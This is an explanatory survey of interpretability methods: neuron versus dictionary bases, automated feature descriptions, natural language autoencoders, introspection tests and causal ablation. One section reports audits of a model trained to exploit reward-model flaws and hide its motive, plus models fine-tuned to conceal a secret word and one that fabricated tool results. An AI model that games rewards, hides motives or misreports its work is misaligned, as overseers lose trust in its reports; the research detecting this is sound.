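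Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to interpret neurons' outputs, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. More than 1% of neurons could still have multiple meanings, because a neuron that promotes one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative never contributes both at once. The J-lens can also miss concepts that have no single-token name.

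They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which addresses the objection that representations change from layer to layer. Another objection was that models spread facts over many neurons. They did usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact.

### Circuits made of neurons

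A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that accounts for a model's behaviour on some task. Researchers had mostly built circuits from SAE latents and similar learned features because they assumed that circuits of neurons would be too large. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars" the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of the benchmark's four sentence patterns, the team chose a circuit using 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences and tested it on 40 other pairs.

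The measure m is the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one. To test a circuit, they replaced every component outside it with that component's average activation:

faithfulness = (m for the circuit alone − m with everything replaced) / (m for the full model − m with everything replaced)

If m is 5 for the full model, 1 with everything replaced and 4.6 with only the circuit kept, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9. Completeness is the same formula applied with the circuit replaced and the rest of the model kept. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, because nothing outside it contributes.

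Two changes made neurons competitive with SAEs. The first was to use the MLP's hidden units. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output vector, where no operation singles out the axes. Circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the output vector.

The second change was RelP, a better way of choosing neurons. It multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between the singular and plural sentences by m's sensitivity to that neuron. It computes this sensitivity by treating each nonlinear step as a linear one that matches the model on that input. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching circuits of SAE latents.

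Agreement is a simple task, so the team also tried 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For that question, RelP selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked the 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering any group except the one about states in general changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. For most of the 50 questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

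These tests support the labels of the main groups, but more than 200 of the selected neurons still have no identified role. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Strong activations in larger models

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the team set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on each run, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

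They then looked at how each neuron's role varied between contexts. They grouped its activations into modes based on which earlier neurons drove them and which later neurons they affected. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that was far more important than the others. One neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. Using only the description, a judge model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The judge could also predict the strength of strong activations token by token. Replacing an ablated neuron's activations with these predictions reversed 73% of the reversible damage.

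The 95% figure comes from a fairly easy test, because a description that says only "Colorado" is enough to reject most random text. Telling Colorado from Utah would be harder. The 73% figure is better evidence because it depends on how the model uses the neuron, but it covers only strong activations.

Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports an audit of Qwen3-32B, which has no experts. He calls the positive and negative sides of a neuron its poles. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

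### What happens to the weak activations

Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. His Titanic neuron also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines, and a Donald Trump neuron responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around Trump. He thinks counting these weak activations mostly adds related topics, but it makes the claim that a neuron has "one main job" harder to defend.

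Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this effect by testing whether the texts that activate one neuron can be told apart from those that activate another. Neurons scored about as well as learned features when the test used only the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when it sampled from the whole range.

Weak activations are safe to ignore if they have little effect on the output. The 2.9% result suggests that this is roughly true on average, but it comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), points out that Goodfire left untouched one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

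The same reply tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In every family of models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total.

| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons needed | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million parameters | 37.9% | About 14,000 |
| 27 billion parameters | 21.5% | About 286,000 |

Neurons are sparse in that most of them matter little for any one token, but an explanation of that token may still involve hundreds of thousands of them.

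The router may also make experts look more selective than they are, because a neuron that receives only tokens about chemistry cannot respond to anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has yet run this check on the Qwen model that Goodfire used, where routing depends much less on token identity.

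Average loss can also hide failures on rare inputs. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that a main purpose of interpretability is to explain and anticipate problematic behaviour in unexpected situations. If such a behaviour depends on activations that are weak on ordinary text, removing them could eliminate the behaviour but increase average loss only slightly.

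### What counts as one concept

Older studies found neurons much less interpretable. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale of 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. The same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the better recent results to modern models and better tools. One of his own earlier tools, for example, used only the text before a token, so it couldn't detect that the Titanic neuron often activates just before the word "boat". As a result, it described the neuron as having "unrelated jobs".

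Part of the change comes from judging neurons by a different standard. Cammarata argues that neurons start by detecting one pattern and extend to related ones during training, a process he calls recursive generalization. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would call the neuron polysemantic, but someone who followed its training would see how the patterns are connected.

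A chain of associations can connect almost any two ideas, so an account of this kind needs a control. For example, judges who don't know which concepts share a neuron could compare real pairs with random ones. If they found random pairs equally easy to connect, the explanation would have little content. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* announces a labelling study that will test the 90% figure.

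Superposition also remains a plausible explanation, at least in small models. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on simple stories and allowed only a few neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. Its neurons scored 43% higher on automated interpretability than those of an ordinary model with the same loss. When they trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, the compression produced superposition. This shows that features can share neurons because there are too few neurons, but not how often this happens in large models.

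### Interference that transfers between models

If networks packed unrelated features together at random, two networks should rarely make the same pairings. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) looked for shared pairings in two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small. It used SAEs to find pairs of features with unrelated descriptions but overlapping directions. Steering along one feature in a pair also made words associated with the other more likely.

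Some of the feature pairings shared by the two small models also affected larger models. The team put short texts that activate one feature in a pair before a prompt, then checked whether words for the other feature entered the model's top 30 predictions. In Llama 3.1 70B, location words did so 28% of the time, compared with 24% after random texts. Several other types of feature showed no clear transfer.

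These effects are small, but they are evidence against purely random packing. They fit Cammarata's view that there is a reason each neuron responds to the particular group of things it does. They also fit the earlier finding by Prieto and colleagues that features which occur together in text can have similar directions, which is a form of superposition.

However, the reasons are often hard to recognise. Gong and colleagues asked two language models to look for a deeper connection in about 459,000 shared pairs, and at least one model found a plausible connection in only 27.7% of them. In a separate controlled test, a judge compared a strongly interfering pair with a weakly interfering pair whose descriptions were equally similar. It chose the strongly interfering pair as more related 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some pairings therefore have a detectable meaning, but people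 cannot necessarily interpret a pattern that recurs across models. The pairs also come from SAE directions, so they inherit the faults of those dictionaries and do not directly measure how many functions a neuron has.

### Groups of neurons

Even a neuron with a clear function may not be the right unit for an explanation. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly work together. They scored each neuron's influence on the next word across ten million prompts, linked neurons that often scored highly on the same prompts, and looked for clusters.

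One cluster has six neurons, each in a different layer, and promotes words that start with a vowel when the previous word is "an". The team measured its effect with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they diverge. When the team removed the six neurons, the median divergence was 4.99. When it instead kept those six, plus four neurons that rank among the most influential on more than 20% of all prompts, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median was 0.053.

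Removing any one of the six neurons had almost no effect, because the others compensated. A researcher who ablated neurons one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered. Other groups are less redundant. For example, removing a single neuron from a group that copies names from earlier in the text raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Requiring one group to account for at least twelve layers reduced the figure to 3.3%. Most predictions therefore still lack an explanation of this kind, though the search will have missed some groups because it covered only the last token of each prompt and assigned each neuron to one group at a time.

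### When to use neurons and when to use a dictionary

The fairest comparison for neurons is with a transcoder, a sparse network trained to approximate what an MLP computes. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders and found that many of their features were close copies of single neurons. In late layers of Gemma 3 27B, these copies made up 37% of the features and 83% of the feature activations. They were also the features most likely to reappear when a transcoder was retrained with a new random seed. In one Gemma 3 4B layer, a transcoder with a million features shared only about 22,000 with a second run, close to the number of signed neurons in the layer (20,480).

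The overlap suggests that, in late layers, a transcoder often recovers neurons the MLP already had. It does not prove that each neuron represents a concept, because copying neurons is an easy way for a transcoder to imitate an MLP.

The same study found that neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, even when the researchers kept only the strongest neurons. The neurons did poorly until the researchers trained a linear map to correct the MLP's output. Transcoders still reconstructed the output vector more accurately, so part of what they capture apparently has little effect on predictions.

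Dictionaries were better than neurons at capturing narrow concepts. For 76% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature activated most strongly on the phrase itself, while the best neuron almost never did. In a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons, the best neuron did so for 20% of phrases. Dictionaries can also isolate a concept that several neurons share. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active in one layer, while the transcoder had features specific to red that each combined two to four neurons.

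Neurons are therefore a good first choice for tracing how MLPs compute an answer, especially in the later layers of a large model. They are also useful when there are no labels to train on. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selected neurons using their descriptions, the texts that activate them and what they write to the residual stream. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

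A dictionary is a better choice than neurons for rare phrases, for concepts that only a combination of neurons expresses, and for early layers, where few transcoder features match neurons. It is also an option for the residual stream and attention outputs, which have no neurons.

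## Describing a feature in words and scoring the description

The directions in a new dictionary are unlabeled, and there are usually too many for people to inspect by hand, according to *DECODE* (2026), a study of how automated descriptions go wrong. Researchers therefore have a language model describe each feature, then score the description by how well it predicts when the feature activates.

### From examples to a label

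In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open pipeline for describing features in words. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model and recorded where each SAE latent was active. For each latent, they gave Llama 3.1 70B 40 activating passages of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked for a short description. One latent activated on phrases about returning, retreating and circling back, and Llama described it as words for directional movement or change. Describing a million latents this way would cost about $200.

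The pipeline needs enough examples. In one Gemma 2 9B SAE with 131,000 latents, about 30% of the latents activated no more than 200 times in the sample, and 15% never activated. Short passages also hide any pattern that depends on text before the passage begins.

### Detection and simulation

In detection scoring, a second language model reads the description and a mixture of passages, and predicts which ones activate the feature. If it accepts 80% of the activating passages and rejects 90% of the others, its balanced accuracy is the average, 85%. In a variant called fuzzing, the model reads passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the description fits those tokens.

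Simulation is more demanding because the scorer must predict the feature's strength at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the feature, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B would cost about $590 by detection and $3,600 by simulation. They also asked people to rate how well descriptions fitted the passages. Fuzzing scores correlated most strongly with these ratings, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

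### A label that fits only the strongest examples

Suppose a feature responds to severe weather, and most strongly to hurricanes. An explainer given only the two passages with the strongest activations might label it "hurricanes", while one given passages from the whole range of activation strengths might label it "weather".

| Passage | Activation | Fits "hurricanes" | Fits "weather" |
|---|---|---|---|
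| The hurricane reached the coast | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Hurricane season starts in June | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| A blizzard closed the airport | 5 | No | Yes |
| Floods covered the valley | 4 | No | Yes |
| The afternoon was warm and sunny | 0 | No | Yes |
| The recipe needs two eggs | 0 | No | No |

If the test uses only the two strongest passages and the two inactive ones, "hurricanes" gets a perfect detection score. On all six passages, it matches two of the four active ones and neither inactive one, which gives 75%. "Weather" also scores 75%, because it matches every active passage but also matches the inactive one about a sunny afternoon.

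The flaw in the description "hurricanes" barely lowers its simulation score. In a simplified version, the scorer predicts one number per passage, 10 for the hurricane passages and 0 for the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual activations is almost exactly 1 on the four easy passages and still 0.88 on all six, because the strongest activations dominate it.

Paulo and colleagues found both kinds of error in real descriptions. Labels based on the strongest examples were better at excluding inactive passages, but became much less accurate as activations weakened. Labels based on the whole range of activations were more accurate at weak activations, but were sometimes too broad to be useful.

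### An early warning about neurons

In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL and scored the descriptions by simulation. Only about 0.6% of the neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined 300 of these descriptions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They generated sentences containing words that fitted each description, and searched a large corpus for other text that activated the neuron.

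Only 64% of the words that fitted a description activated its neuron, and only 50% of the text that activated the neuron fitted the description. Even within this group, descriptions with higher simulation scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

The OpenAI team's test can miss a label that is too broad because it uses only five passages with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The test exposes the error only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of catching the error is about 0.5%, so the label will almost always get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

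Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected answers. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, copying their values from a run with the year 2000 should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by how closely their activations tracked the concept changed it far more often, so the layers contained relevant neurons, but the descriptions were not a reliable way to find them.

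Some descriptions were also too vague to test. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to". Similarly, "mentions of pizza and related food items" leaves it unclear whether pasta counts.

### Newer explainers

One response is to allow each neuron more than one description. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used language-model agents to split the examples that most strongly activate a neuron into separate concepts and describe each one. Another agent then revised each description after seeing its score, for up to about five rounds. Revision raised the correlation between predicted and true activations by roughly 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.52 to 0.62 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. The system still starts from strong activations, so it could make the "hurricanes" mistake for each concept separately.

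In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) generated descriptions of latents without example passages. They added a latent's decoder direction to Gemma 3 27B's activations while the model read a request for a description, and trained the later layers to produce the latent's label from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes feature descriptions. The best version's descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's labels for 52% to 81% of latents absent from training, depending on how the team chose the test set. Without training, the figure was 1% to 3%.

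Neuronpedia's labels come from each feature's strongest examples, so a description that agrees with them may still be wrong. Sometimes the new description was better. Neuronpedia labelled one latent "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model produced "forever", the word on which that latent consistently peaked. When the team added the directions for enthusiasm and coffee, the model produced "love of coffee", which suggests that it had learned to describe directions in general rather than memorising labels.

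### High scores without the description

Even a rough description can separate texts that activate a feature from random ones, as in the Colorado neuron example. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes judging descriptions partly by whether they distinguish one feature from another.

The test passages can also reveal the answer without the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for GPT-2 small. Because of how the software built these tests, activating passages averaged 1.9 marked tokens and inactive ones averaged 3.6. A rule given the number of marks in the inactive passages, but not the description, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models that were given the descriptions.

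Chen's results show that a high score is weak evidence for a description unless it beats the scores of rules like counting marks. They do not show that published rankings of features are wrong, and Chen found no sign that the language models were counting marks. A useful control is to give the scorer another feature's description. On passages without these cues, one scorer's predictions correlated at 0.33 with the true activations when it was given the right description, and at 0.01 when it was given the wrong one.

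### Natural language autoencoders

The methods above describe one direction or neuron at a time. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe a whole activation in a few short paragraphs, whereas a J-lens readout lists single words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced NLAs in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026).

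An NLA consists of two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, reads a prompt in which the activation h takes the place of one token's embedding, and writes an explanation. The second, the reconstructor, sees only this text and produces a vector ĥ. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training raises the probability of those that lead to a smaller reconstruction error.

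A plain copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word. The team therefore first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. After this step, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning raised this to 60% to 80%.

To check whether an explanation reflected something the model used, the team studied a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, the explanation of Claude Opus 4.6's activation mentioned "rabbit", the eventual rhyme. They rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the steering worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

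### Finding a hidden motive

The team also tested whether NLAs could help with an audit. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the models that grade answers during training. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because fabricated documents in its training data said that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. It had also learned to hide its motive. An AI agent questioned the model and inspected its activations to try to find the motive behind its odd habits.

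According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of audits with an NLA, and in less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA mainly helped agents connect a habit to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. When agents could search the pretraining data, which contained the fabricated documents, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing.

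A real audit offers better evidence that the explanations can be right. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which led the team to suspect faulty training examples. They then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

NLAs can also describe differences between models. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted a model's activations from those of copies fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. NLA descriptions of the differences revealed the word for most of the copies.

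The computation NLAs require limits how widely researchers can use them. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end Nvidia processors. An NLA also writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to apply one to every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Why good reconstruction can come with false descriptions

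NLA explanations often contain invented details. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Another named a historical source when the text was only about Korean historical records in general. False claims remained common throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

The training objective allows this because it rewards text that identifies an activation, whether or not the text is true. Suppose the verbalizer always writes "French" for activations from Spanish text and "Spanish" for activations from French text. The reconstructor can learn the swap and rebuild every activation perfectly, although every description is false. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still misdescribe what the activation does.

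Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for one form of the problem, a hidden code in the wording of the explanations. Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced reconstruction quality only slightly, so the reconstructor was relying mostly on their ordinary meaning. That test would not detect the swapped languages, since a paraphrase would preserve the false word. Starting from accurate summaries makes such a complete swap unlikely, but false details that help reconstruction are still rewarded. For example, naming the wrong Korean king may help the reconstructor produce an activation for Korean history.

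The team's own measurements fit this account. Deleting true claims from an explanation damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated false ones. The differences were too noisy to verify individual claims. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable.

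A more informative training signal may help. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, point out that two explanations can receive the same reward even if they fit different sets of activations. For example, one might fit 1 and −1 equally often, while the other fits a bell curve around 0 with the same variance. They receive the same reward because the best single guess for each is 0, with the same average error. Flow-NLA, the method they propose, models the whole range of activations that fit an explanation. On three families of models, it kept the gains from ordinary NLA training while limiting the growth in invented claims.

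Readers can check an explanation's claims about the input against the text, but they can't check claims about what the model is thinking this way. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) created cases where the model's thinking was partly known by giving a Qwen model clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible. When Qwen made up a result without admitting it, a judge looked in the explanations for signs that Qwen knew the result was false, such as "mock license records". The results varied too much between training runs to show which natural language autoencoder was best.

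### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Its training examples come from conversations where the answer is known, often because an instruction in the prompt determined it. Researchers can ask it about a specific property that an NLA's description might omit.

The question can also lead the oracle to guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built oracles by fine-tuning NLA verbalizers on one narrow dataset, and found that rewording a question could change scores by 10%. In one case, the oracle invented a story about memorable brand names to explain a model's answer to a request about bypassing electronic locks. An NLA can invent things too, but it receives no question that could suggest an answer. More varied training might make oracles more reliable.

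### Asking the model itself

A simpler approach is to ask a model about its own activations without training it to read them. But a model can produce a plausible answer from its training text alone. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addressed this by inserting a known concept into the activations and checking whether the model reported it.

Lindsey used a version of the difference of means to compute a vector for a concept such as "bread". He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, added the vector, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never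 reported one.

Two later studies separated noticing an injection from naming it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested 821 concepts on two large open models. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined how Gemma 3 27B detects injections. The figures for Qwen and Llama come from the best layer for each measure.

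| Study | Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 54% | 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 32% | 13% | 0 of 50 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B without its refusal direction | 64% | 24% | 7% |

The models detected injections much more often than they correctly identified the injected concept. When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time, whichever concept the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that these models can detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it. Macar and colleagues traced detection and naming in Gemma to largely separate mechanisms in different layers.

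Some of the detections may only reflect a tendency to say yes, since an injection can make agreement more likely in general. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) raises this objection to yes/no questions. Lindsey found no such increase on unrelated questions, but Lederman and Mahowald found one on questions that resembled the original. With an injection at one of the best layers, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel that it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than this, so the bias does not explain the whole effect at that layer. At many other layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

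The result for Gemma without its refusal direction suggests that training models to refuse requests also makes them deny injections they could otherwise report. However, later training also makes the reports informative. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there had been one.

Models can do much better with training. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) trained a model to report injections, and the model then named 85% of concepts it had not seen in training, with no false alarms in 60 trials. Training in *SAEVerbalizer* produced a similar improvement in agreement with reference labels, which suggests that models need training to put the contents of their activations into words.

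## Testing whether a feature causes the output

A description can predict exactly when a feature activates even if the feature has no effect on the output. Researchers can test for an effect with ablation, steering and swaps, but choosing comparisons that would expose a misleading result takes some work.

### Designing the experiment

Suppose a researcher thinks a group of SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B represents China. The model completes "The capital city of China is" with "Beijing". Before editing anything, the researcher predicts that replacing the China latents with those for Nigeria will change the answer to "Abuja", and that the same replacement will change the answer about China's language to "English".

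Which operation to use depends on the prediction being tested. Ablation tests whether the model needs the feature for its usual answer, and steering tests whether adding the feature is enough to produce an effect. A swap tests the most precise prediction, that the output will change to one particular answer.

Ablation also needs a baseline, the value that replaces the feature's own. Suppose a feature has a strength of 5 on this prompt and averages 4 over all prompts. Setting it to zero removes 5 units, including 4 that later layers may rely on as a constant. Setting it to the average removes only the 1 unit that is specific to this prompt. Zero is a more natural baseline for an SAE latent that is inactive on most text. A third option is the feature's value on another prompt, which is a value the model does produce, although it may not fit the rest of the activation.

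With SAEs, the researcher must also decide what to do about the reconstruction error. If fᵢ is the latent's strength and wᵢ its direction, the edit

h′ = h − fᵢwᵢ

keeps the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The alternative is to edit the code and pass the decoder's output to the next layer, which discards that part too. In that case the right comparison is a run with the unedited reconstruction. Otherwise the researcher may blame the feature for damage that the reconstruction caused.

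Adding a random direction of the same size shows how much any edit of that size disturbs the model. If the edit adds several features, the random direction has to match their combined length. Three directions of length one at right angles add up to a vector of length √3, or about 1.73, so adding each at strength 200 matches a single random direction of length one at strength 346. An unrelated feature can be a stricter control, because later layers may respond more to feature directions than to random ones. Testing the edit on unrelated prompts, such as a request for the past tense of a verb, shows whether it has damaged the model in general.

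The last step is to measure the size and specificity of the effect. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, uses the ratio

specificity = drop in the target output / average change in the other outputs

If the target falls by 2 and the others change by 0.1 on average, the specificity, which is the ratio of the two changes, is 20. A ratio near 1 suggests a general disturbance. The size of the effect also matters, because a drop of 0.002 against an average change of 0.0001 gives the same ratio of 20.

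Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, followed most of these steps with SAE latents whose strength tracks how story-like a text is. They chose the latents using texts rated by a language model, then ablated them on texts rated by people. In Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting rise in prediction error correlated at 0.84 with how story-like the text was. For ten random sets with the same number of latents, the average correlation was 0.04. The ablation also hurt story completion more than random ablations did, without comparable harm to performance on elementary science questions. The random sets were not matched for how active their latents were, so they did not control for the size of the edit.

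### Necessary and sufficient causes

A feature is necessary for an output if removing the feature makes the output disappear. It is sufficient if adding the feature produces the output on prompts that otherwise would not. For a "France" feature and the answer "Paris", the two tests have four possible combinations of results.

| | Adding "France" elsewhere produces "Paris" | Adding "France" elsewhere does not produce "Paris" |
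|---|---|---|
| **Removing "France" eliminates "Paris"** | Necessary and sufficient | Necessary only: the model may also need "capital city" |
| **Removing "France" leaves "Paris"** | Sufficient only: "Eiffel Tower" may also lead to "Paris" | Neither |

These conclusions hold only for the prompts and strengths tested. A feature may be necessary for questions about capitals and irrelevant to questions about landmarks.

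In the best-known demonstration of an SAE feature, Anthropic researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of their Claude models in 2024. The resulting model, "Golden Gate Claude", brought up the bridge in answers on unrelated topics. This showed that amplifying the feature was sufficient to make the model talk about the bridge, but not that the feature was necessary for the model to discuss the bridge normally. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, credit this work with introducing feature steering as a test of behaviour.

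### Backup pathways

A feature can cause an output without being necessary for it. Suppose the score for "Paris" is a + b, where a is the strength of a feature and b = ReLU(3 − a) is the output of a backup component.

| Edit | a | b | Score for "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Ablate the feature | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ablate the backup | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Testing one component at a time would suggest that neither matters, although the feature produces the whole score in a normal run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites evidence that language models contain such backups, which are normally inactive and switch on after an ablation. Researchers can reveal the feature's effect by ablating it while holding the backup at its original value of 0. The J-lens experiments used a similar control by holding a concept's J-space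 values fixed.

Other features in the same activation can also hide an effect. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied latents that each correspond to a single token in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* They subtracted each latent's contribution and measured the change in its token's score, using latents with similar average strength as controls. They also checked whether the token kept its rank in a logit-lens reading of the same layer. They counted the rank as kept if its number at most doubled, with some allowance for tokens near the top.

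| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant effect | Tokens that kept their rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

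In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a latent lowered its token's score in nearly every layer, but the rest of the activation almost always kept the token near its old rank. A researcher who looked only at ranks would have missed the effect.

Cho and colleagues attribute much of the variation to how each SAE family was trained. The Llama Scope figures cannot establish this, because those SAEs cover different models from the others. The two Gemma-3-1B rows are a better comparison because they share a model, and the share of tokens that kept their rank still differs between them by 22 percentage points. How redundant a feature looks therefore depends partly on the SAE used to find it.

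Some of the effect might come from how the team selected the latents. They chose latents whose directions resemble a token's embedding, and removing such a direction could lower the token's score whatever role the latent plays. But when they compared these latents with others matched for this resemblance, the effect remained significant in eight of nine tests.

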